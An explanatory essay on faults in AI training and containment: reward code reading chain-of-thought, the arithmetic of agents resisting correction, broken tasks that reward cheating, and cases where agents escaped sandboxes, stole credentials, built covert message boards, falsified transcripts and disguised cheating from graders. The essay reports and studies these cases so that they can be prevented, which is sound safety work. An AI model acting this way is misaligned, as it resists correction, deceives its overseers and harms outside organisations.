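The sign error had obvious results once somebody looked. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed a less visible fault, in which a model's reward could depend on its chain of thought, the reasoning that current models often write out before they answer or act. Developers read this text to find out why a model did something. If the text affects the reward, a model that intends to cheat can get a higher reward by leaving the intention out, whether or not it still cheats, which makes the chain of thought less reliable for debugging.

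Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states that the company does not train against its models' reasoning text, with two exceptions for Claude Mythos Preview. In the first, Anthropic deliberately used filters with access to reasoning text to screen some of the transcripts from earlier models that it used as training data. The second was a technical error that gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of RL attempts. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that it affected 7.8% of attempts in the training of Claude Opus 4.7 as well.

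The effect on the models is unclear. Anthropic thinks it plausible that the error affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task unnoticed, the success rate in runs with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview is also much more capable than those models, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the error had an effect.

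A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* objected that the fault may have had no effect. If a task has a checkable result, the commenter argued, the reward depends only on whether the model got that result. Someone replied that a reward model might well penalize a stated intention to cheat, even if it was instructed only to judge task completion. The objection is sound for a fixed test that checks only an output file. However, Anthropic says that in some cases the code that had access to the reasoning included preference models, which are a kind of reward model, and the reply is more convincing in those cases.

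Developers could settle much of this by experiment. The post suggests taking stored attempts, changing only the reasoning text, and rerunning the reward code. If the reward changes by more than its ordinary random variation, the reasoning affects it. This test would find the fault before training, and after training it could show which tasks had put pressure on the model's reasoning.

The post also suggests that somebody read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of attempts have the fault, the chance that none of the 100 samples contains it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The reader would have to know that the reasoning should not be there, and the post suggests that not knowing this may have been part of the problem. It estimates that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of one person's time, and that a reliable process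 for catching such faults before training might have taken a couple of weeks. The post admits that these estimates are wild speculation from outside the company.

Sampling works less well for rare faults. According to the post, an earlier, separate error exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples. A reader of 100 samples would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing one, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. But the error was concentrated near the end of training, so the post recommends extra checks on that part of a run. It would also have been easier to undo, since a developer could return to a checkpoint from shortly before the exposure and repeat only the last stretch. A developer might have to repeat most of the RL to undo a fault that runs through 8% of all attempts.

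Anthropic can correct the reward code for future runs, but it cannot tell what a finished model would have been like without the fault. Training a new model may not remove the fault's effects either. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which it had trained in a similar way on transcripts from even older ones. The company considers this an indirect influence on how the model reasons, so a habit of leaving things out could pass to later models through the data.

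How much this matters depends on what the developer uses the reasoning for. Anthropic already has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning gives a complete picture, and the post acknowledges that the company's safety case does not rely heavily on it. One of the post's writers also guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models. The fault is still a troubling engineering failure, because Anthropic had a clear rule about what reward code should be able to access, and the code broke that rule in at least three models before the company disclosed the problem.

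### Incentives under correction

Engineers can correct reward code while the model is idle, but an agent that is still running can interfere with its own correction. If the agent plans ahead, it may have a reason to do so.

Suppose an agent is pursuing a placeholder goal that its developers are about to replace with the intended one. The agent forecasts a value of 100 if they leave it alone and 20 if they edit it. Both figures measure success at the placeholder goal, which an edited agent would no longer pursue. Suppose also that resistance works half the time and reduces the value by 10 whether or not it works. If a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing, resisting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, twice the value of accepting the edit. If a failed attempt leads to the edit, resisting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 50. In that second case, resisting is better than accepting the edit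 whenever its chance of success is above one in eight, because at one in eight the expected gain of 80 × 1/8 equals the 10 lost by resisting.

Better security makes success less likely and increases the downside of trying, but it leaves the 80-point gap in place. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for ways to remove the gap itself. They say a corrigible agent should tolerate or help with attempts to correct it or shut it down, and should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. If a safety measure such as a stop button breaks, the agent should repair it or at least report the fault. When the agent changes its own code or builds other systems, it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it.

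Rewarding the agent for accepting an edit fails if the bonus is too small or too large. A bonus of 60 raises the value of being edited to only 80, so the agent still gains by resisting. A bonus of 100 raises it to 120, so the agent gains by provoking an edit, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose.

Utility indifference, an earlier proposal by Armstrong that the paper develops, compensates the agent for exactly the utility it would lose by being edited, here 100 − 20 = 80. The agent then expects 100 whether or not the developers edit it. Resisting would leave it with at most 90, so it has no reason to resist.

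The known flaw is that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the correction mechanism working. Suppose maintaining the stop button lowers the agent's utility by 1. The agent expects a utility of 99 if it maintains the button and 100 if it lets the button fail. It can also write a helper program that ignores the button, if doing so gives it slightly more utility. Both behaviors violate the paper's last two requirements, even though the agent never resists anyone.

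The payment creates another problem if it depends on what the agent expects given that no edit happens. Suppose the agent's project is equally likely to go well, with a value of 150, or badly, with a value of 50, so the expected value is 100. If the agent can arrange for its developers to edit it only when the project goes badly, the expected value without an edit is 150. The payment raises the edited case to 150 too, so the agent now expects 150 although the project has not improved. Soares and colleagues consider a version of the payment that avoids this, but it still gives the agent no reason to keep the shutdown button working. They conclude that no proposal they know of meets all their requirements, even for the simple task of shutting down when someone presses a button.

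These calculations assume a stable goal, which the early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4 did not seem to have. Developers can at least avoid rewarding the behaviour in training. Anthropic checked whether any of Mythos Preview's training environments made gaining power, resources or influence useful for earning a high reward, or rewarded goals reaching well beyond the task. None scored highly, and people who read the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning. This is useful evidence about what training rewarded directly, but Anthropic acknowledges that harmless power-seeking could in principle generalise to worse forms.

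### Learning from being stopped

An agent can also learn to avoid interruption from experience, without any planning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person stops the robot and brings it inside. The robot may learn to avoid going out simply because people keep stopping it there.

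Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Many RL methods keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the value of taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target. Two well-known rules differ in how they set that target:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all the actions available next
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

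The symbol r is now the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount on future reward. Suppose that carrying boxes outside is worth 10, going back inside is worth 2 and sorting indoors is worth 8, with no discount and no immediate reward for stepping out. Suppose also that a person sends the robot back inside half the time. Q-learning values stepping out at 10, because it uses the value of the best next action even when a person forces a different one. Sarsa includes the forced actions, so it values stepping out at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A robot trained with Sarsa therefore stays indoors, while one trained with Q-learning goes out despite the interruptions.

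Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. They prove that Q-learning meets this definition under certain conditions. Standard Sarsa does not, but it does when modified so that its learning target uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action often enough to learn its value, so they allow some interruptions to fail early in training, with the chance of failure shrinking towards zero. Failed interruptions may be acceptable if the only harm is that a robot gets wet, but they are much harder to accept if the agent has access to live servers.

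The result does not carry over directly to language models. Ziegler and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, a method that adjusts the model based on the rewards its recent attempts earned. If developers interrupt some attempts and score them as failures, the model can learn to avoid whatever led to the interruption, which might include being noticed. If they instead leave interrupted attempts out of the training data, but interrupt only the ones that are going wrong, the model learns only from the rest, which makes a risky strategy look better than it is.

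Safe interruptibility also preserves the original objective, including any bugs. If the researchers had woken up, stopped the run with the reversed reward and resumed it unchanged, a safely interruptible learner would have kept learning to produce obscene text. Stopping an agent gives its developers time to correct it, but they still have to find the fault and remove what the agent has learned from it.

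### A working procedure

A small test run should come before a large one. Ziegler and colleagues first tried their method with a model of 124 million parameters, about a sixth of the size of the main one. Instead of human labellers, they used a program that always chose the continuation it rated as more positive. Because they knew this reward exactly, they could calculate the best possible result and compare their trained models with it. Such a test would quickly reveal a reversed sign. It would miss faults in the human labels and any introduced by later changes to the code, so developers have to repeat it after each change.

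Assertions are checks in the code that halt a program when a condition fails. For a reward, they should check the sign and range of the final number that reaches the training process, after all scaling and penalties. Such checks are common in software and take little effort to add, but a test with known good and bad examples is a proposal made here, prompted by the 2019 bug. Reading random samples and running the altered-reasoning test from the Alignment Forum post are also proposals. Anthropic does describe checking its environments before training for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. It found and fixed numerous problems this way, but some faulty environments got through, and it has not measured how many problems the check misses.

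Making one change at a time is hard when several parts of the system learn at once. In some of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues collected labels, retrained the reward model and trained the language model in one continuous process. A bug in any part would break the whole run. To debug it, they often had to switch to training the reward model by itself, then switch back. They also tended to discover a drop in label quality only after a run had finished, when the bad labels had already influenced the model. Based on these problems, they recommended a batched process as a plan for later work: collecting labels, training the reward model, freezing it, and only then training the language model.

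Anthropic reports a more recent example of isolating a cause. One of its models had begun to refuse too many requests about AI safety research. Anthropic showed that certain stylistic features of the prompts were causing the refusals, and traced the problem to an imbalance between existing datasets. It corrected the imbalance without training on any AI safety research requests, so the improvement on those requests had to come from removing the cause. This is better evidence of a repair than an improvement that follows training on examples of the failed requests.

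To test a suspected cause, developers need saved checkpoints and repeatable runs. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a large Google language model, describes both. On about 20 occasions during pretraining, the model's error suddenly jumped. Each time, the team went back to a checkpoint from roughly 100 steps before the jump, skipped a few hundred batches of data and continued. They also trained on the suspect data starting from a different checkpoint, and the jump did not recur, so the data alone had not caused it. Without saved checkpoints, they might have discarded harmless data and thought the problem solved.

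RL runs are harder to compare. Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same penalty strength but different random seeds sometimes moved very different distances from the original model. They began adjusting the penalty during some runs to reach a chosen distance. They also left error bars off one set of results because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs, which they thought was the largest source of uncertainty. If a single rerun behaves better after a repair, the repair may have worked or the new run may have been luckier. Several reruns with and without the repair would help show which, but few developers would accept the cost for their largest models.

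A rerun also depends on an accurate record of what went into the original. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the company had trained only on the public training examples from ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles. The company later corrected this to say that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture that also included the public test puzzles. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles with one for a semi-private set, on which it had not trained. Anyone who had tried to reproduce the run from the original description would have used the wrong data.

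Rollback means returning to a checkpoint from before the fault and training again with the repaired code. *PaLM* documents it for sudden numerical trouble, where the team can see when the problem began. Extending it to learned behaviour is a sensible proposal, but the starting point is harder to find because bad behaviour can develop for a long time before anyone notices it. If the reward model learned from bad labels, the team has to retrain it as well as restore the main model's weights. Ziegler and colleagues' method suited this, because each time they retrained the reward model, they started from the original language model and used all the labels collected so far. They could have dropped a careless labeller's work at the next retraining, although the language model being trained would still have kept what it learned from the old scores. Rollback also can't restore files that an agent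 has deleted outside its sandbox.

The alternative is to continue from the current weights and train the unwanted behaviour away. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview after early internal use revealed problems such as the model gaining access it should not have had and cleaning up destructively. It added training environments that provoked and penalised these actions. Some began after the misbehaviour had happened, and in these the model learned to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse. The environments gave no reward for finishing the task, since that might have taught the model to do the same things less visibly. Further training takes less work than going back to earlier weights, but it leaves the developer unsure whether the behaviour has gone or has only become rarer in the situations that training covered.

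In either case, the developer needs a fresh behavioural check after the repair. If the team keeps adjusting a model until it passes a particular test, passing is no longer good evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic describes keeping three sets of material separate: a small fixed test that reproduces the problem, which it uses to compare possible repairs; training data for the repair, which comes from a different source; and broader audits and monitoring, which it does not train against or consult repeatedly while developing the repair. This process took several months for blackmail, which the company had found in tests of earlier models. It has not tried to repair some other problems, including models that report their users to outsiders, because it has not yet studied the causes well enough.

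This is good practice, though the account comes from a developer describing its own work. It also depends on whether the held-back checks cover the right situations. The most concerning behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview was found during complicated internal work, and Anthropic's evaluation suite had not revealed it. If a developer had repaired the model and then rerun only that suite, the model could have passed without being tested for the behaviour that needed repair.

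## Broken and impossible tasks in training

Reward code that works as intended can still reinforce a bad habit if the task it scores is impossible. A link may be dead, a file may be missing from the sandbox, or a program may lack the function that the instructions tell the agent to use. An employee would go back to whoever set the task, but an agent in an unattended run has nobody to ask, and a grader that checks only the result gives it no reward for explaining that the task is broken.

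### From a missing file to a message board

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several broken or impossible training tasks. On 8 May 2026, an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent reasoned for a long time, then tried to get online through an internal service that supplied software packages. The attempt failed, but it left a file on the service.

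On 12 May, an agent in another run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the package service asking for it. A day later, a second agent in the same experiment, which could search the internet, needed the same file. When its searches failed, it guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and looked there, using a stranger's access token that was already exposed online. Other agents found the notes on the package service and added their own requests. The notes grew into a message board, and by 26 May agents had reached the open internet, partly with information from the board.

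Another agent had to publish a post on a social media site inside its environment and set the post's updated time to noon on 22 April 2025. The site's interface had no way to do this. The agent explored the environment, found that it had far more control over the machine than the task required, and used that control to change the time. OpenAI says the model earned reward in cases like this.

Only the post shows the whole sequence, from a missing function to a rewarded workaround. The spreadsheet agent failed, and OpenAI does not report any reward for the notes about the database. An agent can learn the same lesson from a task it could have done properly. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original, and let it compare its version's outputs with those of a hidden copy. The agent gained access to the hidden copy, submitted it as its own work and earned reward.

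### How one success becomes a habit

A broken task can have a large effect on training because many RL methods compare each attempt with others at the same task. The model attempts the task several times, and training makes attempts with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Some invented figures illustrate this for groups of 16 attempts, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

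| Group of 16 attempts | Average reward | Proper solution, relative to average | Forbidden route, relative to average | Failure, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound task: 8 proper solutions, 1 forbidden route, 7 failures | 0.56 | +0.44 | +0.44 | −0.56 |
| Impossible task: 16 failures | 0 | none occur | none occur | 0 |
| Impossible task: 1 forbidden route, 15 failures | 0.06 | none occur | +0.94 | −0.06 |

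On the sound task, training reinforces the forbidden route and each of eight proper solutions by the same amount. The model learns nothing from the impossible task while every attempt fails. Once one attempt passes by a forbidden route, training reinforces only that attempt, and about twice as strongly as on the sound task. A broken task that seems merely wasteful can therefore start training the model to break rules, even though the task itself hasn't changed.

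If one attempt in 100 finds such a route, about 15% of these groups will contain at least one that does. Once the rate reaches one in 20, more than half of them will. The rate would grow more slowly if the forbidden routes differed from task to task. But in all the rewarded attempts, the agent met an obstacle and explored whatever else it could reach, and that tendency can carry over to new tasks.

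OpenAI's records fit this account. The company used models to review the reasoning in millions of past attempts, and found that probing of infrastructure outside the task became more common over part of one training run. That run contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face incident. The probing was especially common when expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. Cheating overall also rose, although most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but its more serious forms, such as passing on data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this communication began as a generalisation from training with an official collaboration tool, where agents earn reward by working together.

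### The 198 unsolved tasks

The behavior continued after training. In July 2026, OpenAI ran its agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and the agents set up another message board, which they later used in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's unreleased research model had trained while the earlier board was available.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real security flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in a browser's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets a program with a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn this into a working attack that retrieves a secret string, called a flag. Some of the Linux tasks came from a collection with known working attacks. No task was deliberately made impossible, but for the browser tasks the builders checked only that the supplied input triggered the flaw, and a flaw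 that crashes a program does not always let an attacker take control of it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls a task impossible if nobody could attack the target through the specified flaw, and notes that this is not always easy to determine.

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 made up the remaining 7%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as another to come up:

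(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Because 93% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved. METR read the transcripts and likewise found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task.

A task that no model has solved may still be possible. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the best combination of model and software solved 157 tasks within a two-hour limit, with the targets' standard defences turned off. OpenAI's models had solved 700 at least once, over many attempts and with much larger allowances, so hundreds of tasks that might have looked impossible after the tests by Wang and colleagues were only hard. A later model may also solve some of the 198 unsolved tasks. Conversely, some of the 700 tasks counted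 as solved could be impossible, if the correct answers came from cheating that nobody noticed.

The ratio also has two possible explanations. Difficulty may have pushed agents towards forbidden routes directly, or it may only have kept them running long enough to find one, since an agent stops once it solves its task. OpenAI reports that agents were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the message board the longer they were allowed to work, and that participation varied with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a developer lets a model do. Some of these agents had work limits far above those in OpenAI's products. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by comparing agents on solved and unsolved tasks after equal amounts of work.

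The analysis of training has a similar weakness. After the incident, OpenAI searched its old transcripts using methods it had improved to find the behaviour it had just seen. This can show where the behaviour occurred, but it cannot prove that broken tasks made it more common, because the model was also becoming more capable during the run and the mix of tasks may have changed. Such a search also depends heavily on written reasoning, which can be incomplete. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. An experiment that deliberately trained a model on faulty tasks would provide better evidence.

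### What models learn from cheating

Anthropic published such an experiment in November 2025, in MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or by training it on synthetic documents describing them, then trained it with RL on tasks where those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes this design and an attempt to reproduce the experiment with publicly available models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

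Golechha and colleagues repeated this with four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. They chose programming problems so hard that a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved only about 5% of them, and they left open three ways to cheat. When the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most of the settings tried. When the models were told about the cheats only through about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

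The wider misalignment was much less consistent. One of the worst models, with 7 billion parameters, scored 12.8% on a combined measure of misalignment, mostly because it misbehaved 65% of the time on one test. It scored 2.5% to 5.5% on the others. In two models, the synthetic documents raised the combined score before RL started, which Anthropic had not found in its own model. The replication is therefore stronger evidence that exploitable tasks teach cheating than that cheating makes a model broadly malicious. Golechha and colleagues did not test models above 120 billion parameters, which might behave differently.

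Some of their runs used a KL penalty, the same device that kept GPT-2's writing close to ordinary text. In those runs, models learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem honestly. If this happens in large training runs, a reviewer who relies on the reasoning, as in OpenAI's search through old reasoning, will miss some of the cheating.

In Anthropic's follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that the company knew to be open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside organisations to get an answer key. In one simulation, the model was told that the internet was real and that nothing outside the exercise was in scope, but it attacked another organisation's systems even after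 describing them as real. The checkpoint from which training started never made an unauthorised attack.

Anthropic later ran the model through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, with a task that was impossible to complete honestly. The model attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, with an error range of roughly 26% to 52%. None of the eight Anthropic models it was compared with did so.

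This is the best evidence so far that faulty tasks can cause serious misbehaviour, but it comes from training with a high concentration of them. Ordinary training mixes faulty environments with many sound ones, and the experiment does not show how large a share is needed to produce the effect. The experiment also used the starting checkpoint as its baseline, which is a weaker comparison than the one Golechha and colleagues used, a model that had gone through the same RL with the cheats disabled. Qi and colleagues conclude only tentatively that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the recent incidents.

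The misbehaviour was narrower than the November 2025 result might suggest. The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or where misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. A developer who ran only ordinary behavioural tests would therefore have missed the problem.

### Cheating in AISI's tests

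Models also cheat in evaluations that aren't designed to encourage cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules to reach a goal by a shortcut the task should not permit, whether or not the model intends to deceive. AISI applied this definition to its hacking tests, in which the model is supposed to attack a particular target and leave everything else alone. Another model read each transcript and flagged possible cheating. It probably missed some cases, so the results are lower bounds.

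All five models that AISI tested tried to cheat some of the time, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. It concludes that the details of training matter a good deal, which fits the experiments above, though the comparison cannot show which details matter.

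In AISI's most striking case, a configuration mistake had made an evaluation impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

Asking models afterwards whether they cheated does not help much. They did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their reasoning often did not mention the action in question, but in some cases a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

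### Repairing tasks and graders

The most direct remedy is to make sure every task has a permitted solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to confirm this before they begin a run. For many tasks, a developer could check this by running a known solution in the same sandbox, with the same permissions as the agent. This would have exposed the unreachable spreadsheet files and the missing time setting. The check would have to come shortly before the run, and perhaps again during it, because a file that was there during the check may be gone a day later. OpenAI blames some of its broken tasks on unstable infrastructure.

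Checking that a task is possible is much harder when nobody has a solution. Failed attempts are weak evidence that a task is impossible, because after 100 independent failures the true success rate could still be about 3%. Dropping every unsolved task would remove 22% of ExploitGym, including the tasks best suited to showing that a new model can do something its predecessors could not. A reasonable compromise would be to leave unsolved tasks out of training but keep them for evaluation, where a person can supervise the attempts.

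Developers also need to audit the grader. ExploitGym requires two checks. The first confirms that the agent has the correct flag. In the second, another model reads the transcript to see whether the agent got it through the intended flaw. According to METR, OpenAI's version did not run the second check, so a correct flag from any source would have earned a pass.

Adding that check can lead agents to disguise cheating that they would otherwise do openly. The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the check was running, and hundreds of them worked on ways to make a forbidden solution look legitimate. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. METR reports that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. These two accounts are hard to reconcile. A developer should protect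 the record of an agent's actions before relying on a grader that uses it.

Rewards meant to encourage honesty can also have unintended effects. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was adding many disclaimers to satisfy such a reward, and leaving notes for "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments.

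By that spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. A person had to decide what to do about every automatic flag, and faults accumulated faster than staff could repair them. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, partly because of the errors that had exposed models' reasoning to reward code. It rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new check. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

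That figure is alarming for a company that had been reviewing its environments for more than a year. It also understates the problem, since some faults go undetected. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer. Adding reviewers would not fix this if they applied the same lax standard, so the company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

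Some faults will get through any review, but developers can try to limit what the model learns from them. Qi and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it does not make the model more willing to break rules in general. Anthropic also found evidence that adding environments which train good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking. Both methods are useful backups to review, but neither gives the model an honest way to finish a broken task.

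### Letting the agent stop

An agent that can report a broken task has an alternative to cheating, but training will encourage reporting only if its reward exceeds the expected reward for cheating. If the agent has a 40% chance of passing a broken task by a forbidden route, a report must receive more than 0.4 of the reward for a full pass. If every report receives 0.5, however, the agent also gains by reporting any sound task that it has less than a 50% chance of solving, and those hard tasks are often the ones from which it would learn most.

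Rewarding only correct reports avoids that problem, but it requires knowing which tasks are broken. Developers could break some on purpose. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this for testing. It takes existing programming tasks and changes the automatic tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions fails, so any pass is proof of cheating. Among the more complex tasks, it keeps only those where the original correct solution was confirmed to fail the altered tests.

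GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the complex tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and on 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. Zhong and colleagues then told the models they could stop and ask a person for help if they found an error in the task. On the tasks with contradictory tests, this instruction cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. The instruction had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The models did slightly worse on the original, unbroken tasks, presumably because they sometimes stopped when they should have continued.

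These models are more than a year old, and the experiment tested an instruction, not training with a reward. It still shows that, at least for OpenAI's models, some cheating happened because the models had no honest alternative. The result also suggests adding such an instruction as a first step, since that takes far less work than checking every task.

Other changes had clearer drawbacks. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests but not edit them restored that performance but still allowed some kinds of cheating. Allowing repeated attempts with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues also found that the wording of the instructions had a much larger effect on simple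 tasks than on complex ones. On simple tasks, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any faulty tests, instead of only telling it to pass the tests without changing them, helped cut its cheating from 92% to 1%. On complex tasks, a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54%.

### A test with no permitted solution

Anthropic now includes a broken task in its pre-release testing. After investigating the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking evaluations, the company realised it had never tested an exercise that had no solution within scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It then built a simulated version, in which the model has to find a flag but can only get it by going outside the stated scope, on a simulated internet. Another model simulates the environment and tries to elicit bad behaviour. Anthropic counts a run as severely harmful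 if the model does something like fake an identity, plant a malicious package, deceive a person or break into an outsider's system.

Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models' improvement over Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance. With this many runs, the two-point difference between them is too small to distinguish from chance.

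The absolute rates are harder to interpret. They are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the environment adapts to provoke the model. In every harmful run, the model had also expressed a correct belief that something about the situation was fake. A model that would never attack a real company might still attack one it has identified as simulated. But Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings a simulation while attacking real systems, so its stated belief does little to excuse its behavior. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions in this test arise in real use.

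A related set of tests uses ordinary software and data tasks that the model cannot finish without probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The behaviour therefore occurs in ordinary work as well as in hacking exercises, where it might be more expected. Greater capability does not inevitably lead to it, since Mythos 5.1, the newest of these models, made no attempts.

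Anthropic has not established why, but it suspects that reward hacking accounts for most of the difference between models, and that the newer ones benefited from the removal of exploitable environments. It also looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, a model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. It found examples during RL, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding them. OpenAI saw probing increase over a training run. These are different behaviours in different models, so both findings may be correct, and removing faulty tasks may reduce probing more than it reduces the biased reasoning that accompanies it.

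## Building and checking a sandbox

Sound training tasks give a model fewer reasons to look for a way around the rules, but some models will still look for one. The sandbox determines what those models can reach. In several breaches in 2026, somebody had left the network open, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox.

### Six requirements

In 2016 Babcock and colleagues listed six requirements for a container, meaning software that keeps an AI from breaking the conditions its developers rely on.

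A container has to block every input or output channel that the developers did not intend. Internet access is the obvious example, but an AI might also signal through radio interference, read deleted files that are still on a disk, or store information for a later test. AISI cut off an agent called OpenClaw from all outside networks, apart from internal connections to language models, and asked it to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out the operator's full name and pieced together a timeline of the institute's research. Some of this came from domain names in the network settings. These details could help an agent recognise a test or write a more convincing message to a member of staff.

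The container must also keep the AI from tampering with logs and debugging information, so that programmers see what it actually computed. Checks on the AI's behaviour must be reliable too. For example, a tripwire might stop the run and alert the developers when the AI explores an off-limits part of its environment. The AI should not be able to remove its tripwires or learn in detail what triggers them.

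Developers also need to be able to add measuring tools to a test, rerun the AI on the same inputs and get the same result, so any randomness has to come from a recorded seed. Tests of agents that use tools for many hours can rarely be reproduced this way, because timing and outside data change from run to run. The nearest substitute is to restart the model from a chosen point in a saved transcript, as Anthropic later did to investigate its own incidents.

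After a test, developers must be able to return the hardware to its original state. The AI should therefore never have the access needed to rewrite firmware, the software built into a machine's components, because firmware changes can survive wiping the disk. AIs in tests that run at the same time or on the same hardware should also be unable to communicate with each other. OpenAI's agents had separate sandboxes but could communicate through message boards they set up on a shared package service.

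In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements, but they thought developers could build such software mostly from existing tools.

### What containment costs

The same paper classifies containment measures by how much they burden developers. Some light measures add almost no burden, such as putting the off switch within easy reach. A medium measure noticeably reduces the AI's performance or makes it harder to develop. A heavy measure severely limits performance, development or usefulness, such as letting the AI answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions.

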